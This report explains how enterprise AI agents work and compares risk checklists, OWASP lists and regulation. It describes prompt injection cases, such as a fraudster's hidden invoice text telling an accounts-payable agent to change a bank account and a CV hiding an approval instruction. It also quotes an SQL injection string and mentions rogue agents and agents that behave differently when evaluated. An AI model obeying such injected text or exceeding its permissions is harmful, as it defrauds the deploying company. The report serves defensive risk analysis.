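# Risks and Controls for Generative and Agentic AI Systems in Companies

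## What is an enterprise AI agent, and what did earlier AI checklists ask for?

An enterprise AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses steps in a company's work and carries them out with software tools, often without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and process invoices. The company that runs the system is the deployer, and the company that supplies the model is the provider. Large providers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Often, the deployer's software sends text to the provider's servers and gets text back, and the deployer has no copy of the model.

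Between 2011 and 2020, before companies had agents, US bank regulators, researchers and engineers at Google, and an expert group advising the European Commission published guidance on how an organisation should test, document, monitor and update a model. They had in mind systems that estimate credit losses, predict clicks on advertisements or classify pictures. How much of their guidance applies to agents depends on what an agent does differently. The easiest way to see this is to look at an agent's parts, starting with the model.

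### How a language-model application works

A language model is a program that continues text. Its maker trains it on a very large collection of writing, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The model generates a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, based on all the text before it. The prompt is all the text that goes into the model for one response. The model keeps no memory of earlier requests, so any information it needs from them has to be included in the prompt again.

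In a company application, the prompt has several parts. The deployer writes the system prompt, which gives standing instructions on what the application is for and how it should behave. The user types a request. Many applications then use retrieval, in which the software searches the company's files for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. This lets the model work from a contract or price list that was never in its training data. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, with markers that identify each part. Its output is also text. In the simplest applications the process ends there, and a person reads the summary or draft reply and decides what to do with it.

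OpenAI's manual page *Function calling* defines a tool as a piece of functionality that developers tell the model it has access to, such as looking up the weather or issuing a refund. The developer gives each tool a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the inputs the tool accepts and their types. OpenAI's system inserts these descriptions into the system message, so they are also part of the prompt, and the deployer pays for them by the token. The model can then respond with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs.

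In OpenAI's example, a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model returns a call to a weather tool with Paris as the location. The application runs the lookup and gets 25 degrees. It then sends the tool definitions, the question, the tool call and the result back to the model, which answers in a sentence.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes tool use as a contract in which the deployer specifies which operations are available, the model determines when and how to call them, and the deployer's code, not the model, executes them. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's own servers run the code. The program around the model is a loop. It sends the prompt, checks whether the model stopped to call a tool, runs the tool if so, appends the result and sends everything again. The loop ends when a response contains no tool call, usually because the model has produced its final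 answer.

Engineers call this surrounding software the harness. It connects the model to its instructions, data and tools and carries out the tool calls. It may run on the deployer's machines, the provider's or partly on each, according to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026). Agents can also discover and call outside tools and data sources through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that saves developers from writing a separate connector for each one. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* points developers to a ready-made MCP connector. OpenAI treats MCP tools as one of several kinds of tool, with a setting that can hold a call until someone approves it.

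### When a text generator becomes an agent

In joint guidance from 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies distinguish generative from agentic AI by how the output is used. A generative system makes text, images or sound for a person to use. An agentic system connects the same kind of model to software that lets it act, and it can work towards a goal that isn't fully specified.

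In an agent, the next step depends on the model's last response, and nobody knows in advance how many steps there will be. Access to tools alone does not make a system an agent. A program that always sends an invoice to a model, takes back the total and then runs the same fixed code is not an agent, because a programmer decided every step. Some systems fall between the two.

OpenAI compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent would handle the same invoice. An employee compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything unusual and decides whether to go ahead or ask. Conventional software applies the rules its developers wrote and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and the correspondence around it, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing.

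### One invoice, step by step

An AI agent in accounts payable, the department that checks and pays suppliers' invoices, might read supplier emails and invoices, look up purchase orders and prepare payments. A purchase order is the company's record of what it agreed to buy and at what price. Suppose a packaging supplier emails a PDF invoice for 400 cartons at €12 each, €4,800 in total, and quotes purchase order 7731.

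1. The harness finds the email in the invoices mailbox and starts a task. It builds a prompt from the system prompt (match each invoice to an order, and prepare a payment only if quantities and prices agree), the descriptions of five tools and the text of the email.
2. The model responds with a call to the tool that extracts text from attachments. The harness runs it and adds the invoice's text to the prompt.
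3. The model calls the purchase-order search with the number 7731. The result shows 400 cartons at €12.
4. The model calls the warehouse system, which has a receipt for 400 cartons.
5. The model calls the supplier register, which returns the supplier's bank account and payment terms of 30 days.
6. The model calls the payment tool with the supplier number, the invoice number, the amount and the due date. The tool places a prepared payment in the company's payment system.
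7. The model writes a short note that the invoice agrees with the order and the receipt. The note contains no tool call, so the loop ends. A finance clerk sees the prepared payment and releases it with the rest of the day's batch.

In total, the agent makes five tool calls and the model responds six times. Because the harness sends the model the whole history each time, the sixth prompt contains the company's instructions, the supplier's email and invoice, and the records from three internal systems. Nobody programmed the order of the steps, so if the supplier had left out the order number, the agent might have searched by supplier name and date, or stopped and written to the clerk.

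Commercial products already do much of this. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* describes an agent in Business Central, Microsoft's accounting software for companies, that monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices. It extracts the data from each invoice, identifies the supplier, suggests how to book each line and prepares a draft that a human supervisor can review. Some steps are fixed, with a background program picking up the email and a text-recognition service reading the PDF. Inside Business Central, however, the agent goes through pages and fills in fields as a user would, and "its interaction surface and steps aren't hardcoded". If it cannot identify the supplier with confidence, it stops and asks. It can create a new supplier record when instructed, but the record stays blocked until a person unblocks it.

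The agent also has its own user ID, which appears on every record it creates or changes. Microsoft does not let it post documents, the step that enters an invoice in the ledger. Microsoft's overview lists purchase-order matching as unsupported, though Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 added it. The agent in the carton example does more than Microsoft's, because it reads the body of the email, which Microsoft's product ignores, and continues until it has prepared the payment.

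### Four checklists from before agents

The oldest of the earlier documents is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), 21 pages of prose from two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). It is usually called SR 11-7, the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced SR 11-7 in 2026. The 2011 guidance defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Its guiding principle is "effective challenge", which means that informed and objective people examine the model critically and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed.

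A model's code needs "rigorous quality and change control procedures" so that only approved people can alter it and "all changes are logged and can be audited". Banks need to review each model at least once a year. They should compare forecasts with what later happened and keep an inventory of their models. They should also study overrides, cases where staff ignored or reversed a model's output, because a high override rate often means the model needs revision.

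*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 paper for engineers by Breck, Cai and colleagues, sets out 28 tests based on experience with Google's production systems, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Each test is a statement that should be true, such as "Serving models can be rolled back" or "Dependency changes result in notification". A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for automating it. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with 6 points for data, 5 for model development, 4 for infrastructure and 1 for monitoring therefore scores 1, which on the paper's scale suggests possible serious holes in reliability. Breck, Cai and colleagues interviewed 36 Google teams and found that no single test was in place at more than 80% of them. Perhaps the most important test, checking that a model's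 input values in live service match those in training, was also among the least used. The values can differ because separate code often computes them.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) addresses people who use a model that someone else has built. A model card is a one- to two-page record that a developer publishes with a model. It has nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. There are entries for "Out-of-scope use cases" and for the model's version and how it differs from earlier ones. The paper includes two example cards. One covers the toxicity classifier of Perspective API, a service that scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic, and includes the line "Not intended for fully automated moderation". It also compares version 1 with version 5, because version 1 performed poorly on comments containing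 words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its developers had since worked to correct that.

The fourth document, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), is the only one of the four that is plainly a checklist, and the European Commission calls it one. According to the Commission, more than 350 stakeholders helped pilot a prototype. An organisation assesses itself by answering questions under seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability. One question is "Did you red-team/pentest the system?", meaning whether anyone has staged an attack on it to find its weaknesses. Another begins "Can you trace back which AI model or rules led to the decision(s)".

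Most of the technical items in these documents concern security, audit, monitoring or maintenance. Security means keeping outsiders and unauthorised staff from altering or misusing a system. Audit covers the records and independent checks that let someone establish afterwards what happened and whether people followed the rules. Monitoring means watching the system in use, and maintenance means making changes while keeping it working.

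| Area | Federal Reserve and OCC | Breck and colleagues | Mitchell and colleagues | High-Level Expert Group on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Only approved people can alter model code | Access to pipeline data as tightly controlled as access to raw user data | Risks, harms and out-of-scope uses | Data poisoning, model evasion, model inversion; staged attacks |
| Audit | Change logs, model inventory, internal audit | Reviewed and stored model specifications; reproducible training | Developer, date, version, evaluation results | Logs of decisions; tracing to data and model; outside audit |
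| Monitoring | Outputs against outcomes; overrides | Alerts on inputs, model age and prediction quality | Results for each release only | Quality of inputs and outputs; response to adverse effects |
| Maintenance | Annual review; validation of material changes | Quality check before release, gradual release, rollback | New card with each release | A way to tell when a change merits new review; fallback plans |

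The bank regulators wrote most about independent review and documentation, and Google's engineers wrote most about releases and alerts. Security gets little space outside the EU list, where the three attacks named all target trained models: corrupting the training data, crafting an input that the model misclassifies, and using the model's answers to infer the data behind it.

### What the checklists took for granted

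In 2018, the same accounts-payable department might have used a classifier that gave each invoice a fraud score between 0 and 1. The company would have trained it on past invoices. The classifier would have taken a handful of fields, such as amount, date and supplier number, and any invoice that scored above 0.8 would have gone to a clerk. All four documents suit this classifier well, because it resembles the systems their authors knew.

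Breck and colleagues assumed that a company has its model's code, training data and test results when they called for reproducible training and a code review of every model specification. A model card likewise comes from the developer, and Mitchell and colleagues conceded that its accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The bank regulators, however, devoted a section to models from vendors, whose code a bank may be unable to inspect. They said the bank should then obtain the vendor's test results, rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs slightly and watching the output), check performance against its own outcomes, and have a contingency plan in case the vendor's model is no longer available. The EU expert group also wrote for organisations that procure AI, and suggested that procurement officers help to fill in its checklist.

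The classifier stays the same until the company releases a new version. The earlier documents all allow for models that change. Breck and colleagues wrote mainly about systems that retrain continuously, the toxicity card was written partly to show how much a model can change between versions, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI included a question on systems that keep learning in use. The documents share the idea of a release that the organisation controls or at least sees, with a check beforehand and a version number. Breck and colleagues came closest to addressing changes made by somebody else. They recommended subscribing to the announcement lists of every system the model depends on, and reading them.

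The earlier checklists mostly assume a classifier whose inputs have a known form. The first of the 28 tests is "Feature expectations are captured in a schema". For example, an adult's height should be between one and ten feet, so software can flag any other value. The bank regulators wanted tests over a range of inputs, including extreme ones. Even then, this assumption did not fit every system. Google teams that worked purely with images or audio felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them, and the toxicity classifier accepts whatever people write in a comment box, although it returns only a score. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting evaluations, similarly criticises model cards because their original guidance predates general-purpose AI and centres on traditional evaluation. The EU expert group did allow for the possibility that other agents, "human or artificial",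 might interact with a system in an adversarial way.

Once the classifier has produced its score, a clerk or a fixed rule acts on it. The bank regulators wrote about reports for decision makers and staff who override a model, and their definition of a model requires a quantitative output. A drafted email or a tool call would fall outside that definition, though a footnote asks banks to put more qualitative approaches under a rigorous control process too. The High-Level Expert Group on AI went much further, defining AI to include systems that decide on the best action to take. It asked whether the organisation had a "stop button" or another way to abort an operation safely, and whether it had taken specific control measures for a self-learning or autonomous system. It also accepted that human intervention in every decision cycle is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". But its questions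 about autonomy address the system as a whole, and none covers the separate tools the system can call, the permissions behind each tool or the order in which the system uses them.

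## Which risks do the current lists and official rules name?

A company looking for a list of AI risks in December 2026 will mostly find three. Two are from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation best known for its ranking of weaknesses in web applications. OWASP (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, and in August 2026 it published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications. The third list is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) dates it to 1 May 2026 and calls it the first guidance from these five countries specifically on agents.

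All three are advice. Binding rules exist too, but few of them mention agents.

### How the three lists divide the subject

The LLM list divides the subject by weakness. Its ten entries, in the order SC Media gives them, are:

1. Prompt injection: text from an untrusted source makes the model act against its deployer's intentions.
2. Sensitive information disclosure: the application reveals personal data, trade secrets or passwords.
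3. Excessive agency: the application has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires.
4. Supply chain: someone tampers with a model, data set or software package that the company gets from outside.
5. Data and model poisoning: someone corrupts the data that trains the model or that it consults.
6. Unbounded consumption: nothing limits the computing that a request can use, so an attacker can run up the bill.
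7. Misinformation: people or other software act on a wrong but plausible output.
8. Hidden context exposure: an outsider extracts the system prompt, tool descriptions or other text that users are not meant to see.
9. Vector and embedding weaknesses: flaws in the index behind retrieval let people read or plant documents they should not.
10. Improper output handling: software passes the model's output to a browser, database or command line without checking it.

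OWASP's other list covers agentic systems. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account that quotes the OWASP document at length, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that takes actions, uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. The agentic entries include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. Several apply only where agents work together, such as insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one to the next.

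CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* describes the LLM list as covering model behaviour and the agentic list as covering autonomous behaviour. This is slightly oversimplified, because excessive agency, third on the LLM list, is about autonomy. A company deploying an agent that can send payments needs both lists.

The six agencies sort risks by where in the system they arise, and they don't rank them. Each of their five categories comes with a scenario:

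- **Privilege.** A company gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and inherits its power to approve payments.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer-support agent keeps relying on a permission check made at start-up, when it should check again for each request.
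- **Behaviour.** An employee asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs" as well. It does both, because its permissions allow it.
- **Structure.** Several agents keep replanning and handing each other vague tasks until the system runs short of resources, and then accept each other's invented results as true.
- **Accountability.** A payment goes wrong after planning, retrieval and execution agents have each done a part, and nobody can establish which part caused the error.

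The agencies offer these scenarios as illustrations and don't say how often they occur. The scenarios also overlap. The procurement case, for example, is as much an accountability problem as a privilege problem, because every action carries the agent's own identity and so the audit logs look legitimate.

The table groups entries by the problem they describe. The matches are approximate, and some entries belong in more than one row.

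| Problem | LLM list (2026) | Agentic list (2025) | Six agencies (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text steers the model | 1 Prompt injection | 1 Agent goal hijack | Behaviour |
| Too much access or freedom | 3 Excessive agency | 2 Tool misuse and exploitation; 3 Identity and privilege abuse | Privilege; design and configuration |
| Data or instructions leak | 2 Sensitive information disclosure; 8 Hidden context exposure | No entry of its own | Structure |
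| Tampered components | 4 Supply chain | 4 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Structure; design and configuration |
| Corrupted data or memory | 5 Data and model poisoning; 9 Vector and embedding weaknesses | 6 Memory and context poisoning | Behaviour |
| Output runs as code or commands | 10 Improper output handling | 5 Unexpected code execution | Structure |
| Runaway use of resources | 6 Unbounded consumption | 8 Cascading failures, in part | Structure |
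| People or software trust a wrong answer | 7 Misinformation | 9 Human-agent trust exploitation | Accountability |
| Agents mislead or disrupt each other | No entry of its own | 7 Insecure inter-agent communication; 8 Cascading failures | Structure |
| The agent pursues its goal in a harmful way | 3 Excessive agency, in part | 10 Rogue agents | Behaviour |
| Nobody can reconstruct what happened | No entry of its own | No entry of its own | Accountability |

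If the accounts-payable agent can also edit the supplier register, a fraudster could send an invoice with hidden text telling it to change a supplier's bank account. If the agent makes the change, this is prompt injection made worse by excessive agency on the LLM list, and a goal hijack followed by tool misuse on the agentic list. The six agencies would see a behaviour risk and a privilege risk, plus an accountability risk if the register records only that "the agent" made the change.

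The last row of the table matters most to auditors. Neither OWASP list has a separate entry for missing or unusable records, whereas they make up a fifth of the agencies' classification. A company that bases its controls only on the OWASP lists could easily give logging too little attention.

### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Earlier editions were based on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records, and that 6,639 of them (86%) contained enough detail to sort.

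The practitioners' vote then counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project leaders chose this weighting because the list is a consensus product, and they did not think one noisy year of data should overturn the voters' judgement. The incident data can still move an entry when it differs widely from the vote.

Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh. It ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list according to Invicti. Excessive agency rose from sixth to third, and the vote and the incident record agreed on it. Unbounded consumption rose four places, from tenth to sixth, although Invicti calls excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest. Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth even though OWASP widened what the entry covers. Ranks on this list are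 relative, so a fall doesn't mean that a weakness has become less dangerous.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* sensibly concludes from the misinformation gap that security practitioners think first about attackers, while many of the recorded failures had no attacker. In those cases, the model was wrong and a downstream person or system relied on its output. A person may notice the error in a chat window, but in an agent the same error can become the input to a tool call.

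### Is prompt injection overrated?

Prompt injection is first on OWASP's list for the third time. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that, according to the OWASP document, it would not make the top ten if ranked by incidents alone. OWASP attributes this gap to what it calls a defense effect, in which teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database and the incident count understates the risk.

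Practitioners may instead overrate it. It is well known and easy to demonstrate, and many of the people who discuss it sell protection against it. Wilson, for example, is an executive at Exabeam, a security company (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems*).

A low incident count fits both explanations, so it cannot decide between them. If the defense effect is accepted, no result from the database could have counted against ranking prompt injection first. A high count would have confirmed the ranking, and OWASP reads a low count as a sign that defenders are busy.

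Sensitive information disclosure ranks high in both the vote and the incidents, even though companies have spent money for decades on stopping leaks of confidential data. This suggests that heavy defence does not always keep a risk out of the incident record. Defence could explain the gap for prompt injection only if defences against it were much better than defences against leaks. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which suggests they are not.

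A third explanation is that prompt injection is usually how an attack starts, while databases tend to record its results. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a Chinese-language walk-through of the document, describes a diagram in which OWASP arranges the ten risks in rings, with routes of entry on the outside, conditions that make an attack worse in the middle, and impacts at the centre. If a hidden instruction makes an agent email out a customer list, the public record may describe a data leak without mentioning the instruction. Vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in published products, so an attack on an agent that one company built for its own use would rarely appear there.

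The two rankings alone do not seem to explain why prompt injection came first. If disclosure came second in both the vote and the incidents, its weighted average rank would be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its average would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and disclosure would lead the list. OWASP may have combined scores instead of ranks, in which case a very large lead among voters could have put prompt injection first. But Invicti names the defense effect as the main reason prompt injection kept its place, which suggests that this effect may have been considered in deciding the ranking as well as used to explain it afterwards.

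The incident data do not support ranking prompt injection first, but they measure it too poorly to show that it should rank lower. The reason to take it seriously is that models receive instructions and data through the same channel, and no known method reliably separates the two.

The exact rank matters less to a deployer because much of the advice on prompt injection and excessive agency overlaps. OWASP's main advice on prompt injection, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, is to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to limit what the model may do and what its outputs can reach. Its advice on excessive agency is to cut down the agent's tools, their functions and their permissions. A company that thinks prompt injection is overrated would still have reason to apply these limits, because both the vote and the incidents support concern about excessive agency.

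### What the lists barely cover

Suppose the provider updates the model behind the accounts-payable agent. The old version counted a supplier's 30-day payment period from the date the goods arrived, as the contract requires. The new version counts from the invoice date, so the company starts paying early. This error involves no attack, no corrupt component and no excess permissions.

This is hard to place on any of the lists. Misinformation is the nearest entry on the LLM list, since the due date is a plausible error that other software acts on, but the entry describes wrong outputs in general rather than a change from right to wrong. According to SC Media, the supply chain entry deals with poisoning, tampering and malicious replacement, which don't include a provider's legitimate update. The same gap appears when an employee rewrites one line of the system prompt to make the agent more polite,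 and the agent stops asking about missing order numbers.

The six agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, say slightly more about this. They recommend versioning and rollback, so that a company can return an agent to known good behaviour, and evaluations that include changes in tools and models. They also warn that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical. But these points are brief in a long document about attackers and access, and a reader would not learn from them how to compare two model versions or test a new prompt.

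Security lists leave out model swaps and prompt regressions (losses of correct behaviour after a change to the prompt or the model) because they focus on what an adversary could exploit or what an over-powerful system could damage. Model swaps and prompt regressions are mostly failures of quality and maintenance, and they rarely produce a record in a vulnerability database. The incident data used to correct the vote on misinformation would probably miss most of them.

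The older checklists cover this better because they include items on rollback, dependency changes and validation of material changes. A company that replaced them with the OWASP lists would be much stronger on security but would lose part of its maintenance programme.

### What official rules require in December 2026

**NIST's control overlays are unfinished.** The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls that US federal agencies use and many companies borrow from. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and supplementary guidance. An overlay for agents might explain how the catalogue's least-privilege control applies to an agent's tools.

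NIST plans five overlays: for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, systems of several agents, and AI developers. None is final. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project page last updated in October 2026, lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026. (The new name follows an executive order directing federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".) The outline is a discussion draft that precedes a first public draft, and it covers predictive AI, which includes the invoice classifier of 2018. The page lists no draft for generative AI or agents, so a supplier that advertises compliance with NIST's agent overlay can only be referring to a plan.

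**The AI Agent Standards Initiative has set no requirements.** NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched it in February 2026 to work on the security and standardisation of autonomous systems. In May, Crowell & Moring described its guidance and standards as still under development.

Government contracts may create duties sooner. The same law firm reports a proposed clause that would require suppliers of AI to the US government to keep all relevant logs and other evidence for at least 90 days after a security incident involving government data. It also reports that the Department of Defense plans mandatory cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, and that Congress wants these based on existing documents as far as feasible.

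**US banks have new guidance on model risk.** A bank whose agent policy still cites SR 11-7 needs to replace that reference with the 2026 revision. The revision appears to exclude generative and agentic AI, but a bank should confirm the wording before assuming either way. If agents are excluded, a bank would still have to manage them under its general duties on operational risk, outside suppliers and information security, but it would have no model-specific guidance to follow.

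**The EU AI Act regulates by use.** Its high-risk category covers listed uses, such as selecting job applicants, assessing a person's creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Autonomy alone does not put a system in this category, so an agent that matches invoices to purchase orders normally falls outside it. Crowell & Moring's statement that the Act already classifies "high-autonomy agents" as high-risk is therefore misleading.

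Article 26 sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system must do:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions, and give the job of overseeing it to people with the competence and authority to do so;
- make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, where the deployer controls them;
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a risk;
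- keep the logs that the system generates automatically, where the deployer controls them, for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell employees before using the system on them at work.

The Act uses "provider" more broadly than this reference does. Under the Act, a company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is the provider, even if another company supplies the model. A company that builds a recruitment agent on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic may therefore have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's, including the much heavier duties of risk management and technical documentation. The same can happen to a company that puts a general-purpose agent to a listed use.

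Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for products. A company planning around these dates should check them against the consolidated text in force.

**The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers products.** Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers of products with digital elements have had 24 hours to warn their national response team of a vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. Fines reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, and the rest of the regulation applies from 11 December 2027. Constantin observes that the Act governs products, not how a company deploys an agent. The maker of commercial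 agent software has to report a flaw that attackers exploit, but the Act barely addresses a deployer's decision to give the same software far too many permissions. Yet excessive agency is the entry for which OWASP's voters and incident data both indicate that damage is occurring.

For most agents in ordinary company work, no rule discussed here prescribes specific controls. The most detailed official text is the six agencies' advice, which is stricter than many companies' practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. An agent that pays suppliers without anyone's approval would be hard to reconcile with this advice. An agent that prepares payments for a clerk to release would be easier to justify, though it still handles sensitive bank details.

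### Do agents need a discipline of their own?

The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within their existing cyber security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. They argue that an AI system is an IT system because it runs on software and hardware, communicates over networks and faces many of the same threats. Established principles such as least privilege, layered defences, monitoring and incident response therefore apply. It would also be hard to decide where a separate programme's responsibility ends, since information flows constantly between AI and other systems.

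NIST's plan fits this view because an overlay adapts an existing catalogue. So does the part of the OWASP document that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. Even Mend.io, which sells AI security products, says application security teams have had the main tools for twenty years: least privilege, short-lived credentials, spending limits and a person's approval for anything irreversible. In its view, many companies lack an inventory of the AI components that can act and of what each can reach.

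On the other side, John Sotiropoulos, co-lead of the agentic list, said in OWASP's announcement that agents bring "a fundamentally new threshold of security challenges". OWASP's decision to publish a separate agentic list supports this view, as does some of what the six agencies say. They acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always carry over to agents, that relevant standards are immature, and that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, a problem conventional security teams have little experience with.

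Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, makes a more radical objection in ReversingLabs. Security teams normally review a fixed piece of software and then approve it. Maccherone argues that an agent generates its behaviour anew each time it runs, so there is nothing fixed to approve and more approval steps will not help. Maccherone would focus on detecting failures quickly, finding their causes and letting the system adapt, an approach closer to that of engineers who keep large websites running. On this view, restricting an agent's powers also restricts its ability to repair itself.

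The objection is right that nobody can list in advance everything the accounts-payable agent might write or try, but it is wrong about permissions. A company can decide in advance that the agent's credentials do not allow it to change a bank account, and that restriction applies on every run. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login software, says in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Fast detection also helps, but it comes too late for a payment that has already left the bank.

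The agencies therefore have the stronger case on who should be responsible. Most companies already have people in charge of access, credentials, suppliers and incident response, and a separate AI team would have to work through them. The agencies' position is weaker as an account of all the work involved. Security departments don't normally check that a new model still reads payment terms correctly, and a company that treats everything about agents as cyber security may find that nobody does it.

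## Why can prompt injection not be fixed like older injection attacks?

Security teams have dealt with injection attacks for nearly thirty years, and they have a fix that works for the most familiar kind, SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query most business databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types text into a form field, such as a name or an order number, and the database runs part of it as a command. A single unprotected field can expose the whole database. Prompt injection looks like the same fault, so people with experience in web security often expect the same kind of fix.

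### How programmers stop SQL injection

Suppose an internal website lets staff look up a supplier by name. A programmer could write the query in either of these ways:

```
"SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + typed_name + "'"
"SELECT * FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?", [typed_name]
```

The first line pastes the typed name into the text of the query. This works for an ordinary name. But if someone types `x' OR '1'='1`, the first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the search condition. Since 1 always equals 1, the query returns every supplier.

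The second line is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a query with a placeholder and supplies the typed name separately. The database determines the query's structure without using the name, so nothing in the name can change that structure. It searches for a supplier literally called `x' OR '1'='1` and finds none. This protection doesn't require the programmer to guess what attackers might type or the database to recognise an attack.

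The fix for SQL injection took a long time to spread. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the peak of these attacks to around 2010. By then, many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of break-ins led to safer defaults, and the flaw is now rare.

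### Why a prompt has no placeholder

A prompt has no separate place for data, because instructions, documents and tool results all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve the CV, the model receives it in the same way as the recruiter's instructions.

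The markers between the parts of a prompt show where each passage came from, quite reliably if the harness removes imitation markers from outside text. But the markers are also tokens, which influence the output because of training, and no separate software enforces that influence. A model can follow an instruction found anywhere in its prompt, whereas a database cannot execute a query parameter.

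For this reason, David C suggests that developers think of prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem rather than a form of code injection. A confused deputy is an older security term for a program that a user tricks into misusing privileges the user doesn't have. For example, a print service that can read every file on a server is a confused deputy if it prints the salary list for an employee who isn't allowed to open it. Programmers can fix the print service by making it check the employee's permissions first. David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it has no such internal check to determine whose instruction it is following.

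David C concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The premise is correct for current models, and it rules out a guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives. But it doesn't determine how often a model will be fooled, because models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, and training can make them much better at disregarding instructions that appear in the wrong place.

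The argument from tokens also applies only to models built as they are now. Engineers might one day design a model that processes trusted and untrusted text differently throughout, but the work itself would still present a second obstacle. A supplier's name should never change a database query, but a supplier's email is supposed to change what an accounts-payable agent does. If the supplier writes that it shipped only 380 of the 400 cartons and asks to be paid for those, the agent should prepare a smaller payment. If the supplier writes that it has a new bank account, the agent should neither obey nor ignore the message, and someone should telephone the supplier. Marking text as untrusted cannot separate these two requests, because both come from the same outsider and they differ in what a supplier is entitled to decide.

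David C's cautious conclusion therefore holds, for a stronger reason than the one about tokens. Elsewhere in the post, David C writes that the risk "can't be mitigated". This goes too far if taken literally, since the post then recommends ways to reduce both the likelihood and impact of an attack. A company can also rule out particular harms by limiting the agent's permissions.

### Direct, indirect and persistent injection

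The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's published report on how it tested the model, describes two of the ways attackers can get their text into a prompt. In a direct injection, the user tries to override the developer's or provider's instructions, for example by telling a shop's chatbot to disregard its refund policy. In an indirect injection, third-party content, such as a web page or an attachment, contains an instruction that diverts the agent from what its user asked for. The user is then usually a victim and may never see the text.

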